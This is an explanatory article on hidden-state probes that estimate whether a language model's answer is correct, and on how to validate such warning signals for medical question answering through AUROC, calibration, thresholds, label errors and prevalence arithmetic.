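# Sample size and validation requirements for internal correctness signals in high-stakes AI question answering

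## What an internal correctness signal is

An internal correctness signal is a score that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. It is computed from the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and the answer. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People increasingly ask them medical questions, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. A hospital running such a model would want a warning when an answer is doubtful, so that a clinician can check it before a patient acts on it.

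*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described a model with an extra output, trained to predict whether the model could answer a given question. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the model unchanged and trained a small separate classifier on its internal values. They tested the classifier on topics that were not in its training data. Half of the test sentences were true and half false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier labeled 71% of them correctly with one model and 83% with another. Later work has mostly kept this design, with simpler classifiers and with the model's own answers in place of ready-made sentences.

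### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell used had 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each, so a 300-token answer produces about 39 million numbers. Nobody designed any of these numbers to represent whether an answer is correct. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether it is. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the numbers that tends to be higher when the answer is correct.

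Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give a clear version of the procedure. Take a few thousand questions with known answers and have the model answer all of them. Compare each answer with the reference and label it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Save the hidden state at one chosen token and one chosen layer. Every question has now become a row of a few thousand numbers with a label at the end, and an ordinary statistical method can take over. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes logistic regression as the standard choice. It finds a weight w for each number h in the hidden state, plus a constant b, and computes

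s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The second formula converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. When the model answers a new question, the software applies the same weights to the new hidden state to produce a score.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method. It averages the hidden states for questions the model got right, does the same for those it got wrong, and draws a line from one average to the other. The score is how far along that line a new hidden state falls. Fitting a probe like this takes little data. On trivia questions, 160 examples gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. Measuring how well the probe works takes many more labelled answers than fitting it.

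Researchers choose the token and layer by trial, comparing the options by AUROC, which is the chance that, in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher score (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). Typically, as in *LUMOS* (2026), they test each layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on questions set aside for this purpose. Most studies use the last token of the answer, but in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. When Orgad and colleagues moved the probe from the last token to a token that states the answer itself, AUROC on a trivia set rose from 0.71 to 0.85 for one model, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for another.

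### Before the answer, after it, and from the output alone

The choice of token also determines when the score is available. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt exists before the model starts its answer, so a score computed there is a forecast about this model and this kind of question. A hidden state from the end of the answer also contains information about what the model wrote. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another, but the forecast will be identical both times.

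Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, measured both kinds on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used a version of Qwen 3.5 small enough to run on a laptop. When the model answered directly, without reasoning first, AUROC was 0.59 before the answer and 0.72 after it. They then trained the model further to make its hidden states carry more information about correctness, and the figures rose to 0.64 and 0.84. The forecast made before the answer is weak on these questions even after the further training, but it can still be useful where answers are slow or expensive, because a system can skip an attempt that will probably fail.

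Other warning signals use only the model's output, not its hidden states. One is token probability, which is how likely the model rated the words it produced. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found it a promising predictor of accuracy. Another is agreement, where the user asks the same question several times and counts how often the same answer comes back. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence this way on clinical problems and found overconfidence even in the best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1. A third is stated confidence, where the user asks the model for a percentage. Probes beat some of these signals and only tie with others, but they need little extra computation. A probe adds one multiplication-and-sum to work the model does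 anyway, while agreement requires several complete answers.

The main difference between the two families is the access they require. Many organisations use a model through an API, a connection for sending text to the model and receiving its replies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that the APIs of most widely deployed models expose, at most, the probabilities of output tokens. A correctness probe therefore has to come from the company that holds the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or from someone who runs an openly published model on their own machines. A hospital that buys answers through an API can neither build nor inspect a probe, and it can test one only if the vendor passes on the scores or flags. This is also why nearly all the published evidence concerns open models, many of them small.

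### Ranking, probability and action

Suppose a probe gives an answer a score of 0.8. What someone may do with that number depends on what they have checked.

The least demanding use is ranking. A clinician with time to review 50 of the day's 500 answers can start with the 50 lowest scores, and for that only the order of the scores matters. AUROC is the right evidence here, because it depends on nothing but order. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small open models and got a mean AUROC of 0.775 on MedQA. (Their probes judged right and wrong answers taken from the exam's own options, which is a slightly different task from catching a model's own mistakes.)

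Telling a clinician that an answer has an 80% chance of being right is a stronger claim. It requires that about 80% of all answers with a score near 0.8 are right, a property known as probability calibration. To check it, researchers sort answers into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. Mishra and colleagues found a mean gap of 0.34 across sixteen combinations of model and writing style, while the usual standard for good calibration is 0.05. The probes ranked answers fairly well, but their scores were too inaccurate to use as probabilities. Platt scaling, a correction that passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the gap to 0.135. It did not change the ranking, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. Conversely, if a model gets 70% of its answers right, a signal that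 gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The most important use of the signal in medicine is to flag answers. Someone picks a threshold, and the system withholds any answer that scores below it or sends it to a person. Good ranking does not by itself produce a threshold that works. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that one of their models had written. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classified too many sentences as true, and its accuracy was 64% at the best layer. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. Mishra and colleagues reworded exam questions in several styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand, and computed the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers in each style. For one model, it ranged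 from 0.04 to 1.00. Rewording weakened the probes' ranking by only about 0.10 AUROC on average, but a threshold tuned on one style could be worthless on another.

The evidence for a threshold comes from fixing it first, then counting how many new answers the system flags and how many it lets through.

### The four outcomes of a flag

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the system either flags or releases it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for 100 medical answers. The numbers are rounded from Alkiek and colleagues' results for the small Qwen model, after its extra training, on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

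| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The model was wrong on 31 of the 100 questions, so the error prevalence, the share of its answers that are wrong in this setting, is 31%. Four further rates describe the signal at this threshold:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the system flags: 14 of 31, or 45%. Medical statisticians would call it sensitivity.
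- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags: 10 of 69, or 14%. This is one minus the specificity.
- Coverage is the share of all answers that it releases: 76%.
- The released-answer error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong: 17 of 76, or 22%. The technical literature calls it selective risk.

The error rate among released answers fell from 31% to 22%, which is an improvement, but the detection rate shows that more than half of the wrong answers were still released. Alkiek and colleagues report wrong answers delivered as a share of all questions, which is 17% here. Flagging more answers at random would lower that share but not the error rate among released answers.

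The detection rate concerns wrong answers only and the false-alarm rate correct answers only, so neither depends directly on how common errors are. The released-answer error rate does. Write D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and π for the error prevalence. Then

released-answer error rate = π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

If the model is wrong on 10% of questions instead of 31%, and D and F keep their values from the table, the rate is about 7%. The difference comes from the model making fewer errors, not from the signal catching a larger share of them. The calculation also assumes that D and F stay the same when the questions change, which is a strong assumption because probes often do worse on a new dataset.

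A threshold may flag nothing. Alkiek and colleagues also tried a server set-up that passes hard questions up through four sizes of the same model. Its probes had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on MedMCQA, but the chosen threshold flagged none of the final answers, because each had already cleared the same cut-off on its way through the system. Of those answers, 39.8% were wrong.

### The separate jobs of labelled answers

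All of these numbers come from answers that someone has graded, and developers use graded answers in four ways. Some train the probe, which means setting its weights. Others help the developer choose settings such as the layer and the token. A calibration set is used to place the threshold or to turn raw scores into probabilities. A validation set is used only to measure the finished signal, which must be locked first, meaning that the model version, prompt format, layer, weights and threshold are all fixed before anyone looks at the results.

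These jobs are kept apart because every choice made on a set of answers fits the accidents of that set as well as its real patterns. A probe with thousands of weights can fit quirks of its training questions, and the layer that scores best out of twenty probably owes some of its score to luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer. Few medical projects could set aside that many, so in practice they use the same answers for more than one job. Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer on the same held-out questions on which they then reported its AUROC. This inflates the result somewhat, though probably not by much, as they found that typically eight layers did about equally well. They did separate the jobs when checking calibration, fitting the correction on one half of the held-out answers and testing it on the other, but this left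 only 100 answers in each half. A more flexible correction than Platt scaling did worse, with a remaining gap of 0.234, and they suspect that it overfitted the small sample.

Alkiek and colleagues divided MedQA into 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. They used the development questions to help select the model version, convert scores into probabilities and choose the thresholds. They properly reserved the test questions for the final test. The system's final answers were wrong on 14.3% of the test questions, so the detection rate is based on only about 180 wrong answers.

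## Whether the signal tracks correctness or something correlated with it

When a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.8, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows when it is wrong, and the titles of some well-known papers encourage this. But the conclusion needs four further premises:

- The labels are accurate, so the answers marked as wrong really are wrong.
- The score depends on the particular answer, and not only on how hard the question is, what it is about or how the text looks.
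- The information is specific to this model. A probe on some other model, given the same question, would not do as well.
- The information goes beyond the confidence that already shows in the model's output.

Even if all four hold, the model may not use the information. Researchers fit a probe from outside the model, and Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, points out that a successful probe is not evidence that the model itself has access to what the probe measures.

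A hospital doesn't need to claim that the model "knows" anything, but each premise still matters in practice. A probe that only detects hard questions is useful for deciding what to review, but it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and its threshold may fail when the mix of questions changes. If a probe only duplicates the model's ordinary confidence, the hospital may be able to get the same warning through an API, without access to hidden states. Wrong labels would leave the hospital unable to tell how well the signal works.

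### Difficulty, topic and wording

Suppose a test has 100 anatomy questions, of which the model gets 10 wrong, and 100 pharmacology questions, of which it gets 50 wrong. A signal that scores every anatomy answer 1 and every pharmacology answer 0 has an AUROC of 0.74 (counting ties as half), even though it gives correct and incorrect answers within each subject the same score.

A milder version of this occurs in real data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect answers unsupported by the documents the model was supposed to use. Their AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled, but 0.859 when computed for each task and then averaged. The tasks had different error rates, so simply recognising the task would raise the pooled AUROC. Anyone who reports a pooled AUROC can check for this by also computing it within each subject or source.

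The wording of a benchmark can reveal which answers are correct. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six question sets used to test error detectors. Four of them put both the correct answer and a wrong one into the prompt. A score based only on word overlap between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one general set and 0.71 on a medical set, MedHallu. One hidden-state method reached a perfect 1.0 on MedHallu, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to the way GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers.

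Some of the signal remained on a collection where models wrote their own answers. The word-overlap score fell to chance there, while probes of the kind that Azaria and Mitchell introduced still reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, another such collection, all 22 methods scored near chance, between 0.43 and 0.57, but the probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.894. Those probes were trained on RAGTruth's regular training split, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 answers for training and testing together, which may have been too small.

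Several control tests help to rule such explanations out, and each rules out something different.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher reassigns the labels "correct" and "wrong" at random, then retrains and tests the probe. AUROC should fall to 0.5. If it doesn't, test data have probably leaked into training, or the code has a bug. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this control on a probe for financial questions and got about 0.5. A probe needs to pass this control, but passing is only weak evidence that it tracks correctness. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including difficulty and length, so a probe that relies entirely on shortcuts will also pass.

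Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The probe still reached 0.625, because even random processing preserves traces of the words in the text. A probe on the real model therefore has to beat about 0.63 on these questions, rather than 0.5.

A researcher can test whether a signal reflects simple shortcuts in the text by training an ordinary classifier on only the words and lengths of the question and answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports such a classifier, with 202 features, on trivia questions that a model answered, checked and sometimes revised. Its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.59 for three outcomes, one of them the correctness of the second answer, and it added nothing to the model's own confidence measures. This is good evidence against simple shortcuts in that experiment, but counts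 of common words are a crude summary of a text, and a stronger classifier might find more.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is the most direct way to rule out difficulty and topic, since neither differs between the answers. Kirin sampled several answers per logic puzzle from a small model. It then trained a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for token probability. But on 1,164 further puzzles, token probability combined with simple facts about the puzzle did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05, though this estimate was too uncertain to count as a gain.

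Up to this point, difficulty could explain most of the result. Kirin then compared pairs of answers to the same puzzle, one right and one wrong, and the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time. With only 73 pairs, the uncertainty is around ten percentage points in either direction, but difficulty cannot explain this result because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle. However, a second language model, trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well as the probe, so the text itself contained much of the information. On school mathematics, the same comparison was inconclusive.

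A medical developer could run this test by sampling several answers to each question. The test's one serious gap is that it leaves out every question the model always gets wrong, because it needs at least one right and one wrong answer per question.

### Probes on another model's hidden states

If a model has private knowledge of its own mistakes, its hidden states should predict them better than a different model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) on three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using either its own hidden state at the end of the question or that of a different model given the same question.

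On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage. When Ashuach and colleagues added a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, the advantage of these probes on trivia questions, averaged over layers, ranged from −0.010 to +0.018 AUROC.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this result came from the models being right and wrong on many of the same questions. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma can predict Llama's mistakes quite well by predicting Gemma's own. The result might instead mean that there is no private knowledge and that the probes only detect which questions are hard for all the models. To separate these explanations, the researchers scored the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model got right and the other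 got wrong.

On factual questions, own-state probes now outperformed outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on the trivia questions, again averaged over layers and with the larger model included. In mathematics, own-state probes still had no lead, and outside probes often did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on whether the model being tested can retrieve the fact, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

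On factual questions, the true lead of own-state probes could be smaller than the measured one. The test used only questions on which the models disagree, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because any trace of the other model's own success points to the wrong prediction. This selection makes the mathematics result more convincing, since own-state probes failed to win even with it in their favour. All of these probes made their predictions before the model answered, and a hidden state from the end of the answer may contain more model-specific information.

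Other work also supports the broader point that models tend to fail on the same questions. Across eight settings in English and Chinese, *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72 for predicting a model's failures with a probe on its hidden states, and 0.60 to 0.75 with item difficulty alone. A predictor based on the consensus of other models did much better, at 0.86 to 0.93.

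### The model's ordinary confidence

The simplest alternative to a probe is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, using 12 models from five families and four sets of questions. They scored answers along the line between two averages, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, and used 50 labelled questions to find its direction. This method did as well as a logistic-regression probe.

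Three of the sets test ordinary knowledge, which gives 36 pairs of model and question set. The hidden-state direction did worse in all 36 than the best baseline computed from the probabilities of the answer letters, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points remained. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these questions the direction mostly reflects the answer the model has already selected. The direction did beat cloze scoring, a weaker output baseline that rates each option by how probable its text is, in 34 of the 36 pairs, so a paper that used only that baseline could have reported a success.

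The result reversed on the fourth set, TruthfulQA, which contains questions about popular misconceptions. The direction outperformed the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen 2.5 14B, one of the larger models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 and output signals 0.44 to 0.64, while on ordinary question sets the two were about equal.

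On TruthfulQA, where the model confidently repeats false claims, Armstrong and colleagues also computed a direction from the answers alone, without the questions, and it recovered 96% of the accuracy. It even worked on plain true-or-false statements. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from a general representation of which sentences are true, rather than a record of what went wrong while the model was answering. It is unclear how much this would help detect a wrong drug dose, since a sentence with the wrong number looks as ordinary as one with the right number.

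A probe can predict correctness less well than an output signal and still improve predictions when combined with it. To test for this, researchers need to combine the output-side signals first, then check whether adding hidden states improves predictions on the same answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on cybersecurity questions in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined the text of the question and answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and simple features such as length. The table shows AUROCs for two models. In the open task, the model had to recall catalogue codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses.

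| Model and task | Output-side signals | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden states added almost nothing on open recall, although the second column of figures alone would make it look like the method's greatest success. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that did not exist, and the same codes could appear in both training and test data. With Qwen, a classifier that saw only the code reached 0.983. The hidden states did help on multiple-choice questions, but the size of the gain depended on how thorough the baseline was. Llama's gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of the model's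 responses, which often included an explanation, to the baseline.

Some evidence from medical questions favours hidden states. Alkiek and colleagues compared their answer probe with three standard confidence signals on two medical question sets and one general reasoning set, each in two deployments. In five of the six cases, withholding the answers with the lowest probe scores left fewer wrong answers than withholding the same share using any of the other signals. However, they had trained the model specifically to make its hidden states predict correctness, and compared the probe with each signal separately, not with the signals combined.

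Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models, each with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the percentages the models stated barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the probes' predictions correlated with accuracy (r = 0.73) on topics absent from the training data.

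They then compared the predictions with output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. The difference came from questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Its true accuracy on these was close to zero, but its predicted accuracy was often high and never fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

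The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical ones came from specialties absent from the training set. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and science, the predictions again tracked consistency. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy.

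On questions similar to the training data, the trained signal reflected how often the model gets that kind of question right, which an outside observer could also estimate from a good record of past answers. On other questions, it was close to the model's ordinary confidence. Neither helps much in catching a confident mistake on an unfamiliar topic, which is the mistake a clinician would most want to know about.

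### Confidently wrong answers

Wang's study is the best evidence on the other side because it measures confident mistakes directly. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, mostly from the FinQA dataset. For each wrong answer and a random subset of the right ones, Wang sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. After reweighting to account for the subset, which was used to save computation, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers on FinQA were wrong.

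Among confident answers, the best single output signal had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 across the three models, and a trained combination of four such signals did little better. The probe reached 0.70 to 0.77, beating the best single signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and the intervals for this difference excluded zero for all three models. The probe was especially useful when the model had found the right figures but applied the wrong operation, or had got the sign wrong.

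The probe's lead also helps staff find errors. If they review the 20% of one model's answers that the probe scores lowest, they catch 45% of all its errors. They catch 37% if they instead ask the model whether each answer is true and rank the answers by the probability it gives to "true", and 20% if they select answers at random. For confident errors, the figures are 40% with the probe and 23% with the probability of "true". The probe also did better on confident answers in a second, smaller collection, but with only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, two of the three intervals for its lead included zero.

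One of Wang's comparisons makes it less likely that this result shows a model that knows it is wrong and answers anyway. A probe on the hidden state before the answer began, when the model had processed only the filing and the question, reached 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident answers. Most of the lead was therefore there before the model had written anything. When a model gives the same answer nine times out of nine, the question practically determines the answer, so recognising a question that this model gets wrong is nearly the same as recognising a wrong answer. If all nine answers are wrong, there is also no right answer to the same question to compare them with.

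This fits better with Yax and colleagues than it first appears, because they found that signals can track accuracy close to the training data, and Wang trained and tested on questions from the same collection. Moving the probe to the other collection lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually performed worse than the output signals. The most likely explanation is that a probe can catch confident mistakes if its training data contained plenty of similar ones. A medical team should not expect a probe trained on general questions to catch confident medical mistakes. The team would have to collect confident errors from its own setting and compare the probe with output signals on those errors separately, because an average over all answers can hide an advantage for either one.

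### Mistakes in the labels

All of these comparisons assume that the answers marked as wrong are wrong. Small grading errors can undermine this when real errors are rare. Take 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a grader who catches all 50 but also marks 2% of the 950 correct answers as wrong. That adds 19 false entries, so the "wrong" pile contains 69 answers and 28% of them are actually correct. In general, with error prevalence π and a share e of correct answers mislabelled as wrong,

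spurious share of "wrong" labels = (1 − π)e / [π + (1 − π)e].

The more accurate the model, the more accurate its grader needs to be. If a grader marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, about 4% of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct when the model errs 30% of the time, and about 66% are when the model errs 1% of the time.

Suppose the signal in this example really flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. It will flag about 42 of the 69 answers in the pile, 40 of them wrong and about 2 correct, so the measured detection rate is 61%. A true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as about 0.75. Random mislabelling like this makes a good signal look worse than it is.

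Systematic mislabelling can make a poor signal look better. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) studied ROUGE, an automatic grader that measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference. Three people judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model grader disagreed. The human judges considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE had marked as wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% for the language-model grader. Both figures would have been higher on a random sample, but the difference is large.

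They then retested existing error detectors using the language-model grader's labels. A detector based on token probability, applied to one model's answers to Google search questions, fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584. Length explains much of the drop. A long, correct answer shares a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE tends to mark it as wrong, and any detector that responds to length then appears to detect errors. Janiak and colleagues found that answer length alone could match much more elaborate methods. Scores did not always fall, however. For another model on trivia questions, the same token-probability detector rose from 0.733 to 0.789. These detectors were not trained probes, which are, if anything, more exposed to the problem because they can learn the grader's biases from the training labels and then score well on the test by reproducing them. *Grounding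 Probes* acknowledges this problem in its own result, since the same annotation rules produced both its training and its test labels.

The setup of an experiment can also cause labelling errors. Kirin found that with a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems were marked correct. With twice that limit, 94% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Many of the answers originally labelled wrong had been cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly predict answer length.

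Grading is even harder in medicine. An exam's answer key can contain mistakes or follow a guideline that has since changed, so that a correct answer gets marked wrong. Many real clinical questions also have more than one defensible answer. Even on short factual questions, the three judges in Janiak and colleagues' study did not fully agree (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect). A majority vote gives each disputed answer a single label, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. It is more honest to keep disputed answers as a separate group and report the detection rate both with them counted as wrong and with them excluded.

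To check the grader, Wang had a language model regrade 120 answers and estimated that 4% to 6% of the labels were wrong. Wang also repeated the main comparison under a stricter marking rule, and the conclusions didn't change. That rate of labeling error is tolerable when 30% to 40% of answers are wrong, as they were on FinQA, but if only 5% were wrong, the mislabeled answers could outnumber the real errors.

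When errors are rare, the set of answers that most needs regrading is small. In the example above, clinicians would regrade the 69 answers marked as incorrect, plus a random sample of the 931 marked as correct to estimate how many errors the first grader missed. They should regrade without seeing the signal's scores, since a low score could easily persuade them that a borderline answer is wrong.

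## Overlapping scores and the cost of any threshold

Even if the labels are accurate and the signal tracks correctness, some wrong answers will score higher than some correct ones. Any threshold will therefore release some wrong answers or flag some correct ones, and usually both. How many depends on how much the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap.

### Two bell curves

A simple model of overlap uses two bell curves with the same spread, one for the scores of wrong answers and one for the scores of correct answers. In this model, the average correct answer scores d standard deviations higher than the average wrong one. The score is useless at d = 0, where the curves coincide, but by d = 4 they overlap only slightly.

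AUROC follows directly from d. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random and subtract the wrong answer's score from the correct one's. The difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 means that d is 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that it is 2.33.

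Real scores can fit this model well. In an early version of their study, Armstrong and colleagues used the hidden states of a small Qwen model to score 1,999 candidate answers to science exam questions. The averages for correct and wrong answers were 0.034 apart and the standard deviations were about 0.048, so d was about 0.71. The fitted curves gave an AUROC of 0.691, compared with a measured value of 0.693. Based on those curves, a threshold of zero would flag 57% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones.

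Scores for correct and wrong answers also overlap heavily in medical question answering. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 21,000 answers per model from four medical question sets. The best single neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) separated wrong from correct answers by 0.92 to 1.28 standard deviations, depending on the model, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82. Probes that combined many neurons had measured AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, equivalent to a d of 1.0 to 1.5.

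Even these figures probably understate the overlap on any one kind of question. The model Meditron was wrong on 74% of US licensing exam questions but only 5% of automatically generated research questions, so recognising which set a question came from would raise a probe's AUROC on the pooled answers. Meditron's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on those pooled answers. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the licensing questions alone, it reached 0.58 (a d of about 0.3).

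### The price of catching 90% of errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a hospital wants to catch 90 of them. In the two-curve model, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of the wrong answers, because 90% of a bell curve lies below that point. If AUROC is 0.75, the average score of the correct answers is only 0.95 standard deviations above that of the wrong ones. This is below the threshold, so the system flags Φ(1.28 − 0.95), or 62.8%, of the correct answers, which is about 565 of the 900.

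| AUROC | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong answers | Answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 565 | 14% | 345 | 2.9% |
| 0.85 | 384 | 19% | 526 | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 133 | 40% | 777 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 82% | 890 | 1.1% |

Ten wrong answers go undetected in every row because the hospital fixed the detection rate at 90%. A better signal mainly reduces the number of answers clinicians must review, from 655 at an AUROC of 0.75 to 223 at 0.95.

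If the hospital instead limits false alarms to 5% of correct answers, a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 24 of the 100 errors, and 8.1% of the released answers are wrong. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, calls a medical screening test good if it detects 80% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. This requires the curves to be 2.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96. None of the medical probes above comes close to that AUROC.

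The two-curve model is only a guide, and counts from real answers should replace it where they exist. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that Vankadaru and colleagues tested, 41% of the flagged answers were wrong when the threshold caught 90% of errors. Llama was wrong on 20.8% of questions, so its false-alarm rate was about 33%, compared with the 40% that the two-curve model would have predicted. For the other three models, the false-alarm rates were 40% to 43%, compared with predictions of 52% to 60%. The rates were probably lower than predicted because the generated research questions were easy to recognise and the models got nearly all of them right, so the probes could give high scores to a large block of correct answers.

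### What a flag means when errors are rare

Now suppose the model improves and only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The same signal, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a threshold that catches 90% of errors, flags 18 wrong answers and about 616 correct ones. A clinician who used to find one error in about every 7 flagged answers now finds one in 35.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If π is the error prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

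odds that a flagged answer is wrong = (D / F) × π / (1 − π).

The signal flags 90% of wrong answers and 62.8% of correct ones, so a flag raises the odds of an error by 43% (0.9/0.628 = 1.43), however common errors are. When 10% of answers are wrong, a flagged answer has a 14% chance of being wrong. When 2% are wrong, that chance is 2.8%, slightly lower than the 2.9% error rate among released answers in the 10% case. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, only 11% of flags would be correct at the 2% error rate.

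The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. In *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023) analysed a genetic score for heart disease that flags 12% of people who will develop it within ten years and 5% of those who won't. The score correctly flags one person for every 8 false alarms at age 50, and one for every 23 at age 40, when the disease is rarer.

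Differences in models' error rates also make it hard to compare signals by how often their flags are correct. With thresholds that caught 90% of errors, 74% of the flags on Meditron's answers were correct, compared with 41% for Llama, even though Llama's probe had the higher AUROC and the lower false-alarm rate. Meditron's figure was higher because it was wrong much more often, on 56% of all questions. If Meditron had had Llama's error rate and its probe's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, only about 37% of its flags would have been correct.

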